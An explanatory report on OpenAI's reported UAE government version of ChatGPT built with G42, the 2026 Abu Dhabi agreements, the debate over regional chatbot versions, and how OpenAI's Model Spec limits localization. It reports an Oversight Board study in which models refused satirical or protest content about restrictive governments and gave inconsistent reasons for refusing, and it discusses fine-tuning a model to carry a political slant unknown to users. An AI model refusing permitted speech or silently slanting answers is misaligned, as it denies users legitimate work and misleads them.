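# Regional versions of ChatGPT and OpenAI's global expansion

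## The two versions of ChatGPT planned for the UAE

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It replies to typed questions and requests using a language model, a computer program trained on very large amounts of text. OpenAI has mostly offered the same ChatGPT everywhere. A regional version is one that the company adapts to a single country's language, law, institutions or culture, which the industry calls localization. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula with Abu Dhabi as its capital, may be one of the first countries to get one.

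On 6 February 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a ChatGPT tuned for the UAE, for use by the country's government. OpenAI published a general statement on localization the same day. The ordinary consumer ChatGPT would remain available in the country, and OpenAI would change it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Claims about the government version are therefore easy to misapply to the global version, and vice versa.

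### Who said what

The only statement from OpenAI about the government version came from company officials whom Semafor did not name. They said the fine-tuned ChatGPT was for use by the UAE government.

The more contentious claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the new version would accommodate the local language, the country's political outlook and its restrictions on speech. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That is the most serious claim in the report, but it is one person's account of what a customer hopes to get. It does not establish whether OpenAI has agreed to this or whether anyone has tried to train the model that way.

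The plan was also less settled than the opening of Albergotti's article suggests. The headline describes OpenAI as "in talks" with G42, but the text describes the two companies as already at work. The first sentence presents the speech restrictions as part of the purpose of the tuning, but the article later says that the product "may come with content restrictions" and that the parties were still working out the details. Fluency in the local Arabic dialect seems to have been the most settled part of the plan, and the restrictions the least.

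Some of this hedging disappeared as other outlets repeated the story. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* kept the "may". eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* described a ChatGPT "designed with content restrictions" and called the political line "a key goal" of the project, rather than something the UAE hoped for. eWeek cites Semafor for the political line, so its firmer wording is not independent evidence. Stronger claims elsewhere may also come from the same article and the same single person.

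### The two versions side by side

The table sets out the two versions as Albergotti described them in February 2026.

| | Government version | Global version in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The UAE government; unclear whether this means only its staff or also members of the public who use its services | Anyone in the country who uses the ordinary consumer ChatGPT |
| Method of adaptation | Fine-tuning, a form of further training | Unspecified; OpenAI "plans to tailor" the product to local law |
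| Language | Fluency in the local Arabic dialect | No change mentioned |
| Restrictions | Possible, according to unnamed people; one of them added the hope for a political line | Only where Emirati law prohibits certain content |
| Notice to the user | None mentioned | A message when content triggers a restriction |

The promise to inform users, in the last row, applies to the global version. Albergotti mentions no such promise for the government version, the one that might carry a political line. OpenAI may well intend one, but Albergotti's report is not evidence that both versions would include the notice.

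It also matters who would use the chatbot, which is uncertain. A tool that helps civil servants draft letters has a small audience that already works for the state, but if ministries offer the same chatbot to the public, a slant in its answers reaches anyone who asks about a visa or a school. The verb "project" in the unnamed person's account fits a public audience slightly better than an internal tool, but it is weak evidence because it is a single word in a reporter's paraphrase.

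### The example about gay rights

As an example of how a notice might work, Albergotti wrote that "in the future, if a country prohibits the promotion of LGBTQ+ content", people there who ask about gay rights might get a message saying the request violates local law. Because the example appears in an article about the UAE, directly after a paragraph on Emirati law, a quick reader can easily conclude that ChatGPT in the UAE refuses questions about gay rights, or that OpenAI has agreed that it will.

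Albergotti reported neither. The example concerns an unnamed country and a future possibility. It also illustrates the global version, so it isn't evidence of what the government version contains. It does give an idea of how broad a restriction OpenAI might have to apply. The law in the example bans promotion, but the message goes to people who merely ask. We can't tell from a hypothetical whether OpenAI would really draw the line there or whether the example is just loosely worded.

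### What G42 is

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group of AI companies. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family and a brother of the UAE's president. He is also the government's national security adviser and, as Albergotti notes, runs the country's largest sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's money.

The overlap makes it hard to tell OpenAI's partner from its customer, because a senior member of the government chairs G42, the local partner. In an ordinary software contract, a supplier might resist a government's demand for slanted answers, and the local partner might side with either. G42 is also involved in the Stargate data centre project, and MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, owns shares in OpenAI.

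G42 works through subsidiaries, and two similar names appear in the 2026 announcements. In February, Abu Dhabi's government signed a partnership with "Inception, a G42 company". The November agreements name a G42 subsidiary called Inception42.

### How a company adapts a language model

OpenAI makes a model in stages, and the word "fine-tuned" in the Semafor report refers to a late one.

Pre-training comes first. A computer breaks an enormous collection of text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next piece, and the computer compares the prediction with the actual next piece. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right piece slightly more probable. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in the languages and styles in the collection. This stage takes huge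 amounts of computing. Albergotti wrote that repeating it for each market would cost too much, and that only the United States and China can build models of this class. This is why the UAE is interested in an adapted American model, even though it has tried for years to develop its own Arabic models.

Post-training is all training after pre-training. A pre-trained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a certain tone. Fine-tuning is post-training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer collects requests and the answers it wants, and training makes answers like these more likely. In a related method, people or other models score several answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

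Albergotti described OpenAI's approach as adding new layers to the model. This fits techniques in which the developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small extra set to work alongside them. In other techniques, the developer changes the original parameters directly. OpenAI has not said which it would use for the UAE, but the difference is small for users. Either way, the change affects every answer the model gives, not just those on a list of forbidden topics.

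Fine-tuning is well suited to improving a model's use of the Emirati dialect. Emiratis write formal documents in standard Arabic but speak a Gulf dialect, which makes up a much smaller share of the world's written text, so a model can be good at standard Arabic and clumsy in the dialect. A person familiar with the technique at OpenAI told Semafor that subtle adjustments let the model make better use of dialect samples already in its pre-training data. Fine-tuning may therefore need only a modest number of good examples.

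A system message is a set of instructions that OpenAI places before a conversation, and it does not change the model's parameters. Users usually do not see it. OpenAI could instruct the model to leave out material that a given country's law prohibits and to tell the user that it has done so. The company can rewrite a system message in minutes and use different ones in different countries with the same model. It could also run a separate filter that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. Either method would suit the global version Semafor described, because its changes are few and come with a notice, but Albergotti did not report which one OpenAI had in mind.

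None of these methods gives a government as much control over a model as it has over a newspaper or website. Albergotti pointed out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and that users can sometimes get it to ignore its restrictions (known as jailbreaking). Officials can check that a post has been removed, but they have to rely on tests to judge whether a model will ever write a certain sentence.

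### From October 2023 to autumn 2026

OpenAI and G42 have been partners since October 2023, according to The Decoder. That year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began stopping regularly in the UAE on fundraising trips.

In September 2025 the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, received Altman. Sheikh Tahnoon and Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, attended, according to *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025) on the president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Abu Dhabi's AI university gave Altman its first honorary doctorate. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, and the crown prince, who would watch the signing of the 2026 agreements, were therefore both in contact with Altman months before Semafor's report.

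That report came out on 6 February 2026. Four days later the Department of Government Enablement (2026), which is in charge of Abu Dhabi's digital government, announced its partnership with Inception, a G42 company. The announcement does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT, though Semafor's readers could have mistaken the partnership for the OpenAI project because it involved a G42 company and a government customer and was announced the same week. It describes a procurement product that registers suppliers automatically and offers "virtual purchasing assistants" for repeat orders, and another product that matches Emirati job seekers with posts. The department also said that it had a pipeline of more than 200 uses of AI and that more than 100 were already running, so a chatbot for officials would be one of many.

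Abu Dhabi is spending 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on its digital services by 2027 and wants to become the first "AI-native" government, Rashid (2026) reported in October in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*. The emirate's TAMM app offers more than 1,000 public services. Since October 2025, the app has included AutoGov, which renews licences, pays bills and books routine medical appointments for residents who agree to it.

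Also in October 2026, the department said it had launched GovGPT, a platform with AI tools for the daily work of Abu Dhabi's government employees, according to Al-Ittihad's *«التمكين الحكومي»: تزويد موظفي حكومة أبوظبي بأدوات الذكاء الاصطناعي الآمنة والموثوقة* (2026). Its purpose is close to what OpenAI officials described to Semafor in February. The name is weak evidence of a connection to OpenAI, because "GPT" is a technical abbreviation for a type of language model and many unrelated products use it.

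### The agreements of 2 November 2026

On 2 November 2026, Altman met Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled in Abu Dhabi, who then watched OpenAI and local institutions sign four agreements. The fullest official account is from the state news agency WAM, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

The agreement on government services, which Abu Dhabi and OpenAI call the Machine-Readable Government initiative, is the most concrete of the four. They convert a defined set of policies and regulations into a form that software can process. An AI system then helps officials with routine checks on whether applications, such as those for permits or certificates, comply with the rules. Each assessment must cite the rule it is based on so that an official can look it up. Officials make the final decision and remain responsible for it.

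A first pilot on food imports is already running with the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes the AI-native government as a goal and this pilot as all that exists today. Nobody has announced how many other services will follow.

The other three agreements have less to do with officials and their paperwork:

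- ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, signed with OpenAI and Inception42 to use OpenAI's models across its operations. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, said that ADNOC was the first energy company to do so.
- Mubadala, a sovereign investor owned by the emirate, signed with the same two companies. It will use AI to analyse investments, look for opportunities and assess risks.
- Inception42 and OpenAI signed a five-year agreement to spread the use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education across the UAE. This is where education comes in. Inception42 contributes consultants and experience with applications, OpenAI its models and engineers.

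The food-import pilot uses what WAM calls OpenAI's "UAE inference residency". Inference is running a finished model to produce answers, and residency here means that this computing happens in data centres inside the UAE. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, described the same arrangement as a local inference service. The arrangement affects where the government's data goes and which country's courts and police can reach the machines, but not how the model answers. OpenAI could run an unmodified model in Abu Dhabi or one with an Emirati political slant in Texas, so the local data centres are not evidence that a local ChatGPT exists.

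### Whether the agreements include the government version

No known source links the November agreements to the government version. Neither WAM's text nor Free Press Journal's account, which also draws on Reuters, mentions the Emirati dialect, content restrictions or a ChatGPT fine-tuned for the UAE.

There is a case for a connection, but it rests on inference from the timing and the five-year agreement. A senior Abu Dhabi official told The National, a newspaper in the emirate, that the partnership behind the government project began early in 2026 (Essaid, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 6 November 2026). Semafor's report dates from the same months. The five-year agreement covers government use throughout the UAE, and a G42 subsidiary is a party to it. If OpenAI and G42 did finish a ChatGPT for the UAE's government, this contract would be a natural way to supply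 it.

However, the work that Abu Dhabi has described does not need a fine-tuned model. A general model can check an import application against a regulation and cite the right clause if someone supplies the text. Dialect hardly matters for this task, and a political line would not help with it. The partnership that began early in the year could have been this rule-checking project from the start, unrelated to the one Semafor heard about.

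The intended customer also differs. OpenAI officials spoke of the country's government, which most naturally means the UAE's federal government. The Machine-Readable Government initiative belongs to Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, which has its own departments and budget. The two governments are close, since Abu Dhabi's ruler is also the UAE's president, but a tool for one would not necessarily be used by the other.

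OpenAI is not prominent in the federal government's own AI announcements. On 23 November the government presented mira, an assistant that is to help citizens and residents with government services from March 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). Four days later it named nine companies that will train federal employees to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists Inception42, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services among them, but not OpenAI. Because these are training partners, the list shows little about whose models the ministries use, but it does show that the government deals with several of OpenAI's competitors at once.

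As of 5 December 2026, neither OpenAI nor G42 nor the UAE has publicly announced a release, launch date or cancellation for the government version. The most recent description of it dates from February, when the details were undecided. The project may still be under way, since a chatbot for officials needs no public launch, and a government that wanted its political outlook built into one would have little reason to advertise it. GovGPT or mira could contain OpenAI's work, but a similar purpose is not enough to identify either as the product Semafor described.

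## The main views on regional versions

The government version is unreleased, so outsiders cannot test it and mostly argue about regional versions in general. OpenAI has published a general policy, Emirati officials have talked about culture and national identity, and free-expression groups have studied existing chatbots or warned about AI that Gulf states build for themselves. Comments on the UAE project itself, including those by Albergotti, The Decoder and the blogger Issandr Amrani, are a few sentences each.

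### Adapting a shared model

The fullest case for regional versions is OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on the day of Semafor's report. OpenAI says governments increasingly see AI as critical infrastructure, like electricity. To be useful in a given country, AI has to work in the local language and accent, respect local law and reflect "cultural norms and values". But only a few countries can develop a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), so OpenAI concludes that the rest should adapt the best model available to get a local product of global quality. According to the company, governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just a translated chatbot.

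Sovereign AI is AI that a country controls to some degree, but people disagree about how much control the term requires. OpenAI uses the term loosely enough to include a product that a country adapts from an American company's model.

OpenAI also promises that its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, will limit what governments can change in any deployment. For products it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI says localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If these limits hold, a government that wants a frontier model in its own dialect has to accept rules it would not have written, and regional versions spread those rules.

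Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also argued in May 2025 that partnerships would help countries determine their own future in AI, even though most cannot afford to build a competitor (Fortune, 2025). George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with national governments. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) warned of a widening gap between countries that make full use of AI and those that don't. Among the more than 70 countries that use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others. He wants partnerships that fit each country's needs and capacity.

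Osborne's figures support using AI more strongly than they support adapting it to regions. Vietnam and Pakistan rank among the world's top users of OpenAI's agentic tools, and Osborne does not attribute either country's ranking to a regional version.

When OpenAI launched the programme, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*. By this OpenAI largely means American and Chinese AI. The plan already included localized versions of ChatGPT, with a focus on health care and education, but Axios noted that OpenAI had left open how far it would customize them. Lehane said only that there would be no single approach for all countries and that "we do want to make sure we're protecting individual freedoms".

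This argument is reasonable if the alternative to an adapted ChatGPT is a Chinese model that follows Beijing's line, but weaker if the alternative is the ordinary ChatGPT, which the UAE already has.

Emirati officials worry more about how chatbots describe their country than about cost. In November 2025 Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, announced a test called AI in the Ring, which asks chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about Emirati history, culture and social norms. Al Olama said that people will ask these systems about the country's history and traditions, and that "we must know what view these systems have of the UAE" (Al Qaydi, 2025, *UAE launches 'AI in the ring'*).

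*Gemini Named Most Culturally Aligned AI in UAE's First-of-its-Kind Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the first results. A committee of Emirati experts judged 5,200 answers from 11 models and ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, ahead of two OpenAI models. Al Olama said AI should "reinforce national identity rather than dilute it". His office has some reason for concern, since 48% of the UAE's Generation Z name AI tools as a primary source of information.

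A small country with its own dialect can fairly complain when a foreign chatbot gets its customs wrong. But the experts judged each answer on accuracy, nuance and alignment with national values, so an answer about Emirati history could lose marks for being false or unwelcome, and the ranking does not show which.

G42 gives a more practical reason. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that "AI cannot be developed by a single company or a single nation" and that the UAE's main partners were American technology companies. He expected only a handful of large companies to keep investing heavily in the computing needed to train models (Reddy, 2026, *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). G42 would rather sell the computing that runs finished models, and Xiao claimed it could reach nearly four billion people from Abu Dhabi. G42's marketing chief, Faheem Ahamed,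 told Time in 2025 that the company saw other AI firms as possible collaborators rather than competitors (Booth, 2025).

In these remarks, neither Al Olama nor the G42 executives mentioned the government version or asked for a chatbot with a political line. The remarks show why the UAE wants an adapted model, but not how much adaptation it wants.

OpenAI's statement doesn't help much with that either, because the only example it names is an easy case. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT that follows the local curriculum for students in Estonia. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) ranked Estonia's internet the freest of 38 countries in this year's survey by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. The Estonian government is unlikely to ask for anything that would test OpenAI's limits.

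### Censorship inside the product

Free-expression critics fear that a state's restrictions and messages will become part of the product. The Decoder took the UAE project as a sign that AI models are cultural products whose output reaches every part of society, so even small changes in how they describe a culture or its history can have lasting effects. It added that China and the United States also try to control what their own models produce.

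This argument is stronger for a chatbot than for a state newspaper, because the newspaper's readers know who publishes it and can discount what it prints. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a regulation or help with a history essay gets any slant mixed in with useful work, and may never see how another version would have answered.

Nicolas Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, uses the phrase "censorship-by-proxy" for speech restrictions that reach users through a model, whether or not anyone intended it. Suzor sits on the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, about what people may post. The phrase comes from an experiment on large language models (LLMs) that the Board published as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

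The Board's researchers asked ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, for satirical poems and protest flyers about the leaders and governments of ten countries. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or do not enforce them. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The researchers sent their requests from Australia to computers mostly in the United States, so the models refused to criticise governments whose laws did not apply to the user.

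The researchers also asked the models whether people should support or protest against each government. They declined about equally often for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the government was restrictive, often citing the danger to the protester. That advice could be sensible for someone in Bangkok but makes less sense for someone in Australia.

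Suzor stresses that the Board does not know the cause. The pattern could come from the training data, from safety measures that interact in unexpected ways, or from deliberate restrictions. Poor checking could explain much of it. The Board used only a few prompts and did not include the UAE.

Even so, the experiment matters for both sides of the argument about regional versions. If speech restrictions can get into a model that nobody adapted for a government, a company that adapts one on purpose could presumably restrict it much more. But the result also means that the global version is not a neutral standard, so an Emirati official has some grounds to complain that ChatGPT already carries someone's political assumptions.

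The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, including fine-tuning, and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law. It does not ask companies to stop adapting their models, but it wants users to get a specific notice whenever law, company policy or government pressure, including informal pressure, has shaped an answer. *That Violates My Policies*, from the think tank The Future of Free Speech, likewise covers both company rules and national laws, since either can limit what a chatbot will write.

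Other critics have written about the Gulf but not about this project. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) concerns Humain, a Saudi company building its own language model. The Centre argued that such models affect how people understand current events and that, without human rights safeguards, the investment would further restrict activists and public debate online. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) gives a similar warning about governments that oversee investment in domestic AI in countries with few safeguards. Both warnings concern AI that states build or fund at home, so they give no reason to think that an Emirati model would be freer than an adapted ChatGPT.

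Sherwood News addressed the UAE more directly, comparing OpenAI's talk of "democratic rails" with the human rights records of the Saudi and Emirati monarchies. Access Now, Article 19 and SMEX, three groups that campaign on digital rights or free expression, have made no known statement on the government version. Their silence is weak evidence of approval, because they have no product to examine.

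Critics also worry that other governments will ask for the same. If OpenAI gives one government a version with its own speech restrictions, it can no longer tell the next one that this is impossible or that it never does so. Rules on social media offer a rough parallel. Vesteinsson describes how Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, the first in the world and meant to protect children, took effect in December 2025, and how Indonesia implemented its own in March 2026. In April, Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would check ages only through a government identity system. This would tie accounts to real names, which could help identify critics in a country that routinely jails people for what they post. The bill still lacked full approval at the end of May.

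The parallel has a weakness, because governments are already asking OpenAI for national versions and didn't need the UAE's example to do so. The example could still change what they expect OpenAI to agree to. Whether it does depends on which requests the company turns down, and it has published no list of refusals.

### Control that stays abroad

Amrani, who comments on Arab politics as The Arabist, found the Semafor story odd for a different reason. He asked why the UAE doesn't rely on the language models it developed itself, even if they are less advanced.

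Amrani only asked the question, but there is a serious argument behind it. A customer who gets a fine-tuned ChatGPT does not gain the ability to make the next one. OpenAI decides when to retire a model, what to charge and which uses to forbid, and if it replaces the underlying model, someone has to do the fine-tuning again. The customer depends on these decisions, made in San Francisco, even if the model sounds perfectly Emirati and runs in Emirati data centres.

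It also depends on decisions in Washington, and OpenAI has been open about this. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* offered to help governments build sovereign AI "in coordination with the U.S. government". When it launched OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI wrote that partner countries would also invest in its Stargate data centre project, and thus in "continued US-led AI leadership". Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that Lehane hoped the Emirati deal would help "lead as many countries as possible onto the U.S. rails". Someone who wants national control of AI could cite these statements as reasons not to take part.

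Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations said that the data centre deal forces the UAE to choose between American and Chinese technology, according to MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* (2025). He expects the Chinese AI already in Emirati surveillance systems to stay there for years, so the choice would be incomplete.

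A government that wants more control can fund a national model, or at least the computing and skills to make one. Brazil has announced a $4 billion plan for sovereign AI, according to Tech Policy Press. The alternative is to use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and alter it. Once a government has downloaded the model, it can fine-tune it without permission and keep using it even if the developer later regrets publishing it, but it still relies on the developer for better models.

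OpenAI's partner G42 also supports open models. In July 2026 it joined an alliance started by the chipmaker Nvidia, and Xiao said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The National (2026) reported that Al Olama told a United Nations meeting the same month that AI must be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" if the world is to avoid tyranny. Neither man was rejecting OpenAI, and Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with the company a few months later. G42 can sensibly buy from OpenAI while supporting open models, and customers with an alternative tend to get better terms.

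National control may be less complete than it looks. In *Could G42 become a frontier AI developer?*, miclchen describes conditions on G42's advanced chips, including continuous monitoring of how the company uses them. If the UAE trained its own model on these chips, it would be free of OpenAI's rules but still subject to American supervision of the hardware.

The other difficulty is that a national model could make censorship worse, even though it would address the complaint about foreign control. OpenAI might refuse to train a model to repeat a government's political line, but a ministry can fine-tune an open-weight model without anyone's consent, and it isn't bound by OpenAI's Model Spec to tell users what it has changed.

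### Controls that may not hold

Albergotti doubts that any of these arrangements will give governments the control they want. In the opinion section of the Semafor article, he argued that AI models will be much harder for countries to control than social media, which they learned to censor and manipulate.

Albergotti's first reason is technical. Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed material at the request of governments, and their staff and software have become good at finding it. Language models pose a new problem because their answers vary and users can jailbreak them. His second reason is that people have other options. Some open models are becoming small enough to run on a smartphone, and he expects that dissidents and opposition parties could pass around versions that question authoritarian rulers or produce banned images. Governments would have no company to pressure over those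 copies, as they do with OpenAI.

Other controls offer some support for this, since determined people often get around them. Vesteinsson cites an early survey in which 85% of Australian children under 16 said they still used social media after the ban, and some had fooled the age checks.

Even where governments cannot make every model comply with their rules, they can make the others difficult or dangerous to use. Iran cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days in 2026. Russia keeps a register of approved services that stay available during shutdowns, and has told internet providers to block people who use virtual private networks, which disguise where a user is connecting from. A model already on a phone would keep working through a shutdown, which favours Albergotti's view, but someone has to put it there first, and the owner risks being caught with it.

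Albergotti also wrote that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic will get plenty of business from people who want AI to make them more productive and have no interest in politically sensitive questions. This is probably true, but it undercuts his main argument. People who never ask such questions have no reason to look for an uncensored model, and if the chatbot they use at work has a political slant, they will still be exposed to it.

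His argument is therefore stronger against bans than against slanted answers. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but they get no such hint when a fluent answer leaves out an inconvenient fact. A government could shape opinion even with a model that some users could trick, as long as most people accepted the first answer they got.

The technical point is also a problem for OpenAI, because if fine-tuning cannot guarantee that a model will follow a government's line, OpenAI's own training cannot guarantee compliance with the Model Spec either.

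### What the disagreement turns on

Hardly anyone objects to a chatbot that speaks good Emirati Arabic. The disagreement is about what else comes with it, and it turns on five questions:

- Which of OpenAI's rules bind each version? OpenAI's case depends on its limits, but it attaches some of them to every deployment and others only to products that it offers directly to consumers. A government version might not count as a consumer product, and then the promise not to alter the substance of the facts might not cover it.
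- Can OpenAI adapt the language without altering the substance? OpenAI's policy assumes that it can, while The Decoder treats even small changes as important. Some choices are hard to assign to either side. Emiratis write "Arabian Gulf" where Iranians write "Persian Gulf", and the choice between them is a matter of local usage and of politics.
- Is a notice an adequate safeguard? Both OpenAI and the Oversight Board want users to know when the law has shaped an answer. But the Board found that models give unreliable reasons for their refusals. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. It is also easier to announce that something is missing than to announce a slant.
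- Is the UAE typical? Altman said in November that Abu Dhabi and the UAE were setting "a bold, global standard" for the use of AI, Gulf News reported, and the local newspaper's editorial board agreed in The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026). Few other countries can offer OpenAI a giant data centre and investment on the same scale. If the UAE is an exception, critics have less reason to fear a precedent, and OpenAI has less reason to hold it up as an example.
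- Who can walk away? OpenAI can refuse a demand more easily if it can afford to lose the customer, and the UAE can insist more easily if it has somewhere else to go. The UAE has at least one other American supplier. In 2025 it offered every university student a free year of Google's Gemini, the model that came first in its own cultural test, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

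## Which of OpenAI's rules cover each version

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets the limits on what a government can change. OpenAI first released it in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. It begins with an overview for human readers, which includes OpenAI's commitments about how it will let people use its models. Most of the rest is instructions to the model, with examples of good and bad answers.

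Both parts matter for the UAE because the instructions govern what a ministry or user can get the model to do in a conversation, and the commitments limit what OpenAI may build for a customer.

### Levels of authority

A model can receive conflicting instructions from OpenAI, from the business whose app it runs in and from the person typing. OpenAI ranks instructions at five levels, and the model should follow the higher-ranking one:

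- **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation, including OpenAI. Most are prohibitions, such as the one on detailed instructions for making weapons.
- **System:** rules that OpenAI can change through a system message. Developers and users cannot change them.
- **Developer:** instructions from a customer that builds a product on OpenAI's models.
- **User:** requests from the person using the product.
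- **Guideline:** defaults that the model can drop when the context suggests it. Someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly agreed to some swearing.

Every rule in the Spec also has a level, which determines who can override it. The objectivity rule is at user level, so a developer or user can override it, but only with an explicit instruction. By default, the model should rely on evidence for factual questions, describe the significant views on disputed ones fairly, and take no side on most moral questions.

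In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The correct answer is "No", followed by an argument. A neutral answer counts as a violation because it ignores the developer's instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about that instruction. It generally allows developers to do this, although its Usage Policies forbid some forms of deliberate deception.

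OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says an explicit instruction is required so that any change in the model's factual stance is "transparent and legible". This works well when the user writes the instruction, but if a ministry writes it and its staff see only the answers, the change is not legible to the staff.

Under a root-level rule, the model must not quietly follow a hidden instruction in a way that would mislead users. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should mention that it can't answer in miles. OpenAI makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential.

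### Red lines for every deployment and for consumer products

Some of the commitments OpenAI calls its red-line principles apply to every deployment of its models. OpenAI promises that nobody may use the models to facilitate severe harms, including persecution, mass surveillance, war crimes and terrorism. It also rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for eroding civic participation, and it promises to safeguard people's privacy when they use AI.

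According to OpenAI's February statement on localization, these universal red lines also apply to OpenAI for Countries, so a contract with a government does not override them. They would clearly prohibit the UAE from using its version to search residents' messages for signs of dissent.

Other red lines cover only "first-party, direct-to-consumer products including ChatGPT", meaning products that OpenAI itself provides to individuals without an organization in between. For these products, OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It also promises to be open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, particularly when local law changes that behaviour in ways that could affect human rights. Localization of these products should never override a rule above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

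The objectivity rule is at user level, one step above guideline, so OpenAI's promise about localization protects it. OpenAI may not make one-sided answers the default for a whole country, though a person can still ask the consumer ChatGPT for one.

The promise does not cover the rule "No topic is off limits", because that rule is only a guideline. Under it, the model should not avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive. OpenAI gives the example of a question about Tiananmen Square, and counts a vague answer about the square's cultural significance as censorship. On a strict reading, localization could override this guideline. That probably matters little in practice, since an answer that leaves out the 1989 massacre would also break the objectivity rule.

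OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer red lines, but requires only that they follow its Usage Policies.

### The exemption for legal compliance

In its February 2026 statement, OpenAI wrote that localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts". Unlike the corresponding passage in the October 2025 Spec, this sentence has no exemption. On its own, it is a stronger promise than the Spec's, because removing a paragraph about a political prisoner would change the substance of an answer even if the law required the removal.

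In the next item of the same statement, OpenAI promises to tell users when ChatGPT omits content because of legal requirements. The most sensible reading of the two texts together is that OpenAI won't alter the facts in a consumer product to suit a country's culture or politics, but will leave some out to comply with its law. Quoting only the sentence about substance and balance therefore overstates what OpenAI has promised.

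The exemption's scope then depends on what counts as legal compliance. Following a published statute clearly counts, and granting an informal request from a ministry should not. Obeying a regulator's order under a vaguely worded law is harder to classify. The exemption also favours governments that can legislate easily. The UAE's federal assembly is only advisory, so the country's rulers could pass a law to get a restriction that OpenAI had refused to make as part of localization.

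Under the rule "Comply with applicable laws", OpenAI instructs the model to follow local law only in ways consistent with the red-line principles, and to refuse requests where necessary. If the law requires the model to omit information beyond the Spec's own limits, the model must state in each response what type of information it left out and why. It must also identify anything it added. A government could therefore use the law to stop the model from discussing a subject, but not to make it present the official position as its own unprompted account.

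This rule applies to all "local deployments", not just consumer products. It therefore seems to require notices in the government version too, although Albergotti reported them only for the global version. But it is a system-level rule, so OpenAI could switch it off for one customer with a system message. Doing so in the consumer ChatGPT would break the commitment to transparency. G42 and the ministries could not switch it off if they had only a developer's authority. If the government version had no notices about legal omissions, OpenAI would have either chosen to leave them out or failed to enforce its own rule.

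### Which text is current

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The September update created the present order of authority. It renamed the top level "root" and placed it above OpenAI's own system messages, which had ranked equally with it. The October update mostly concerned mental health and emotional reliance on the model.
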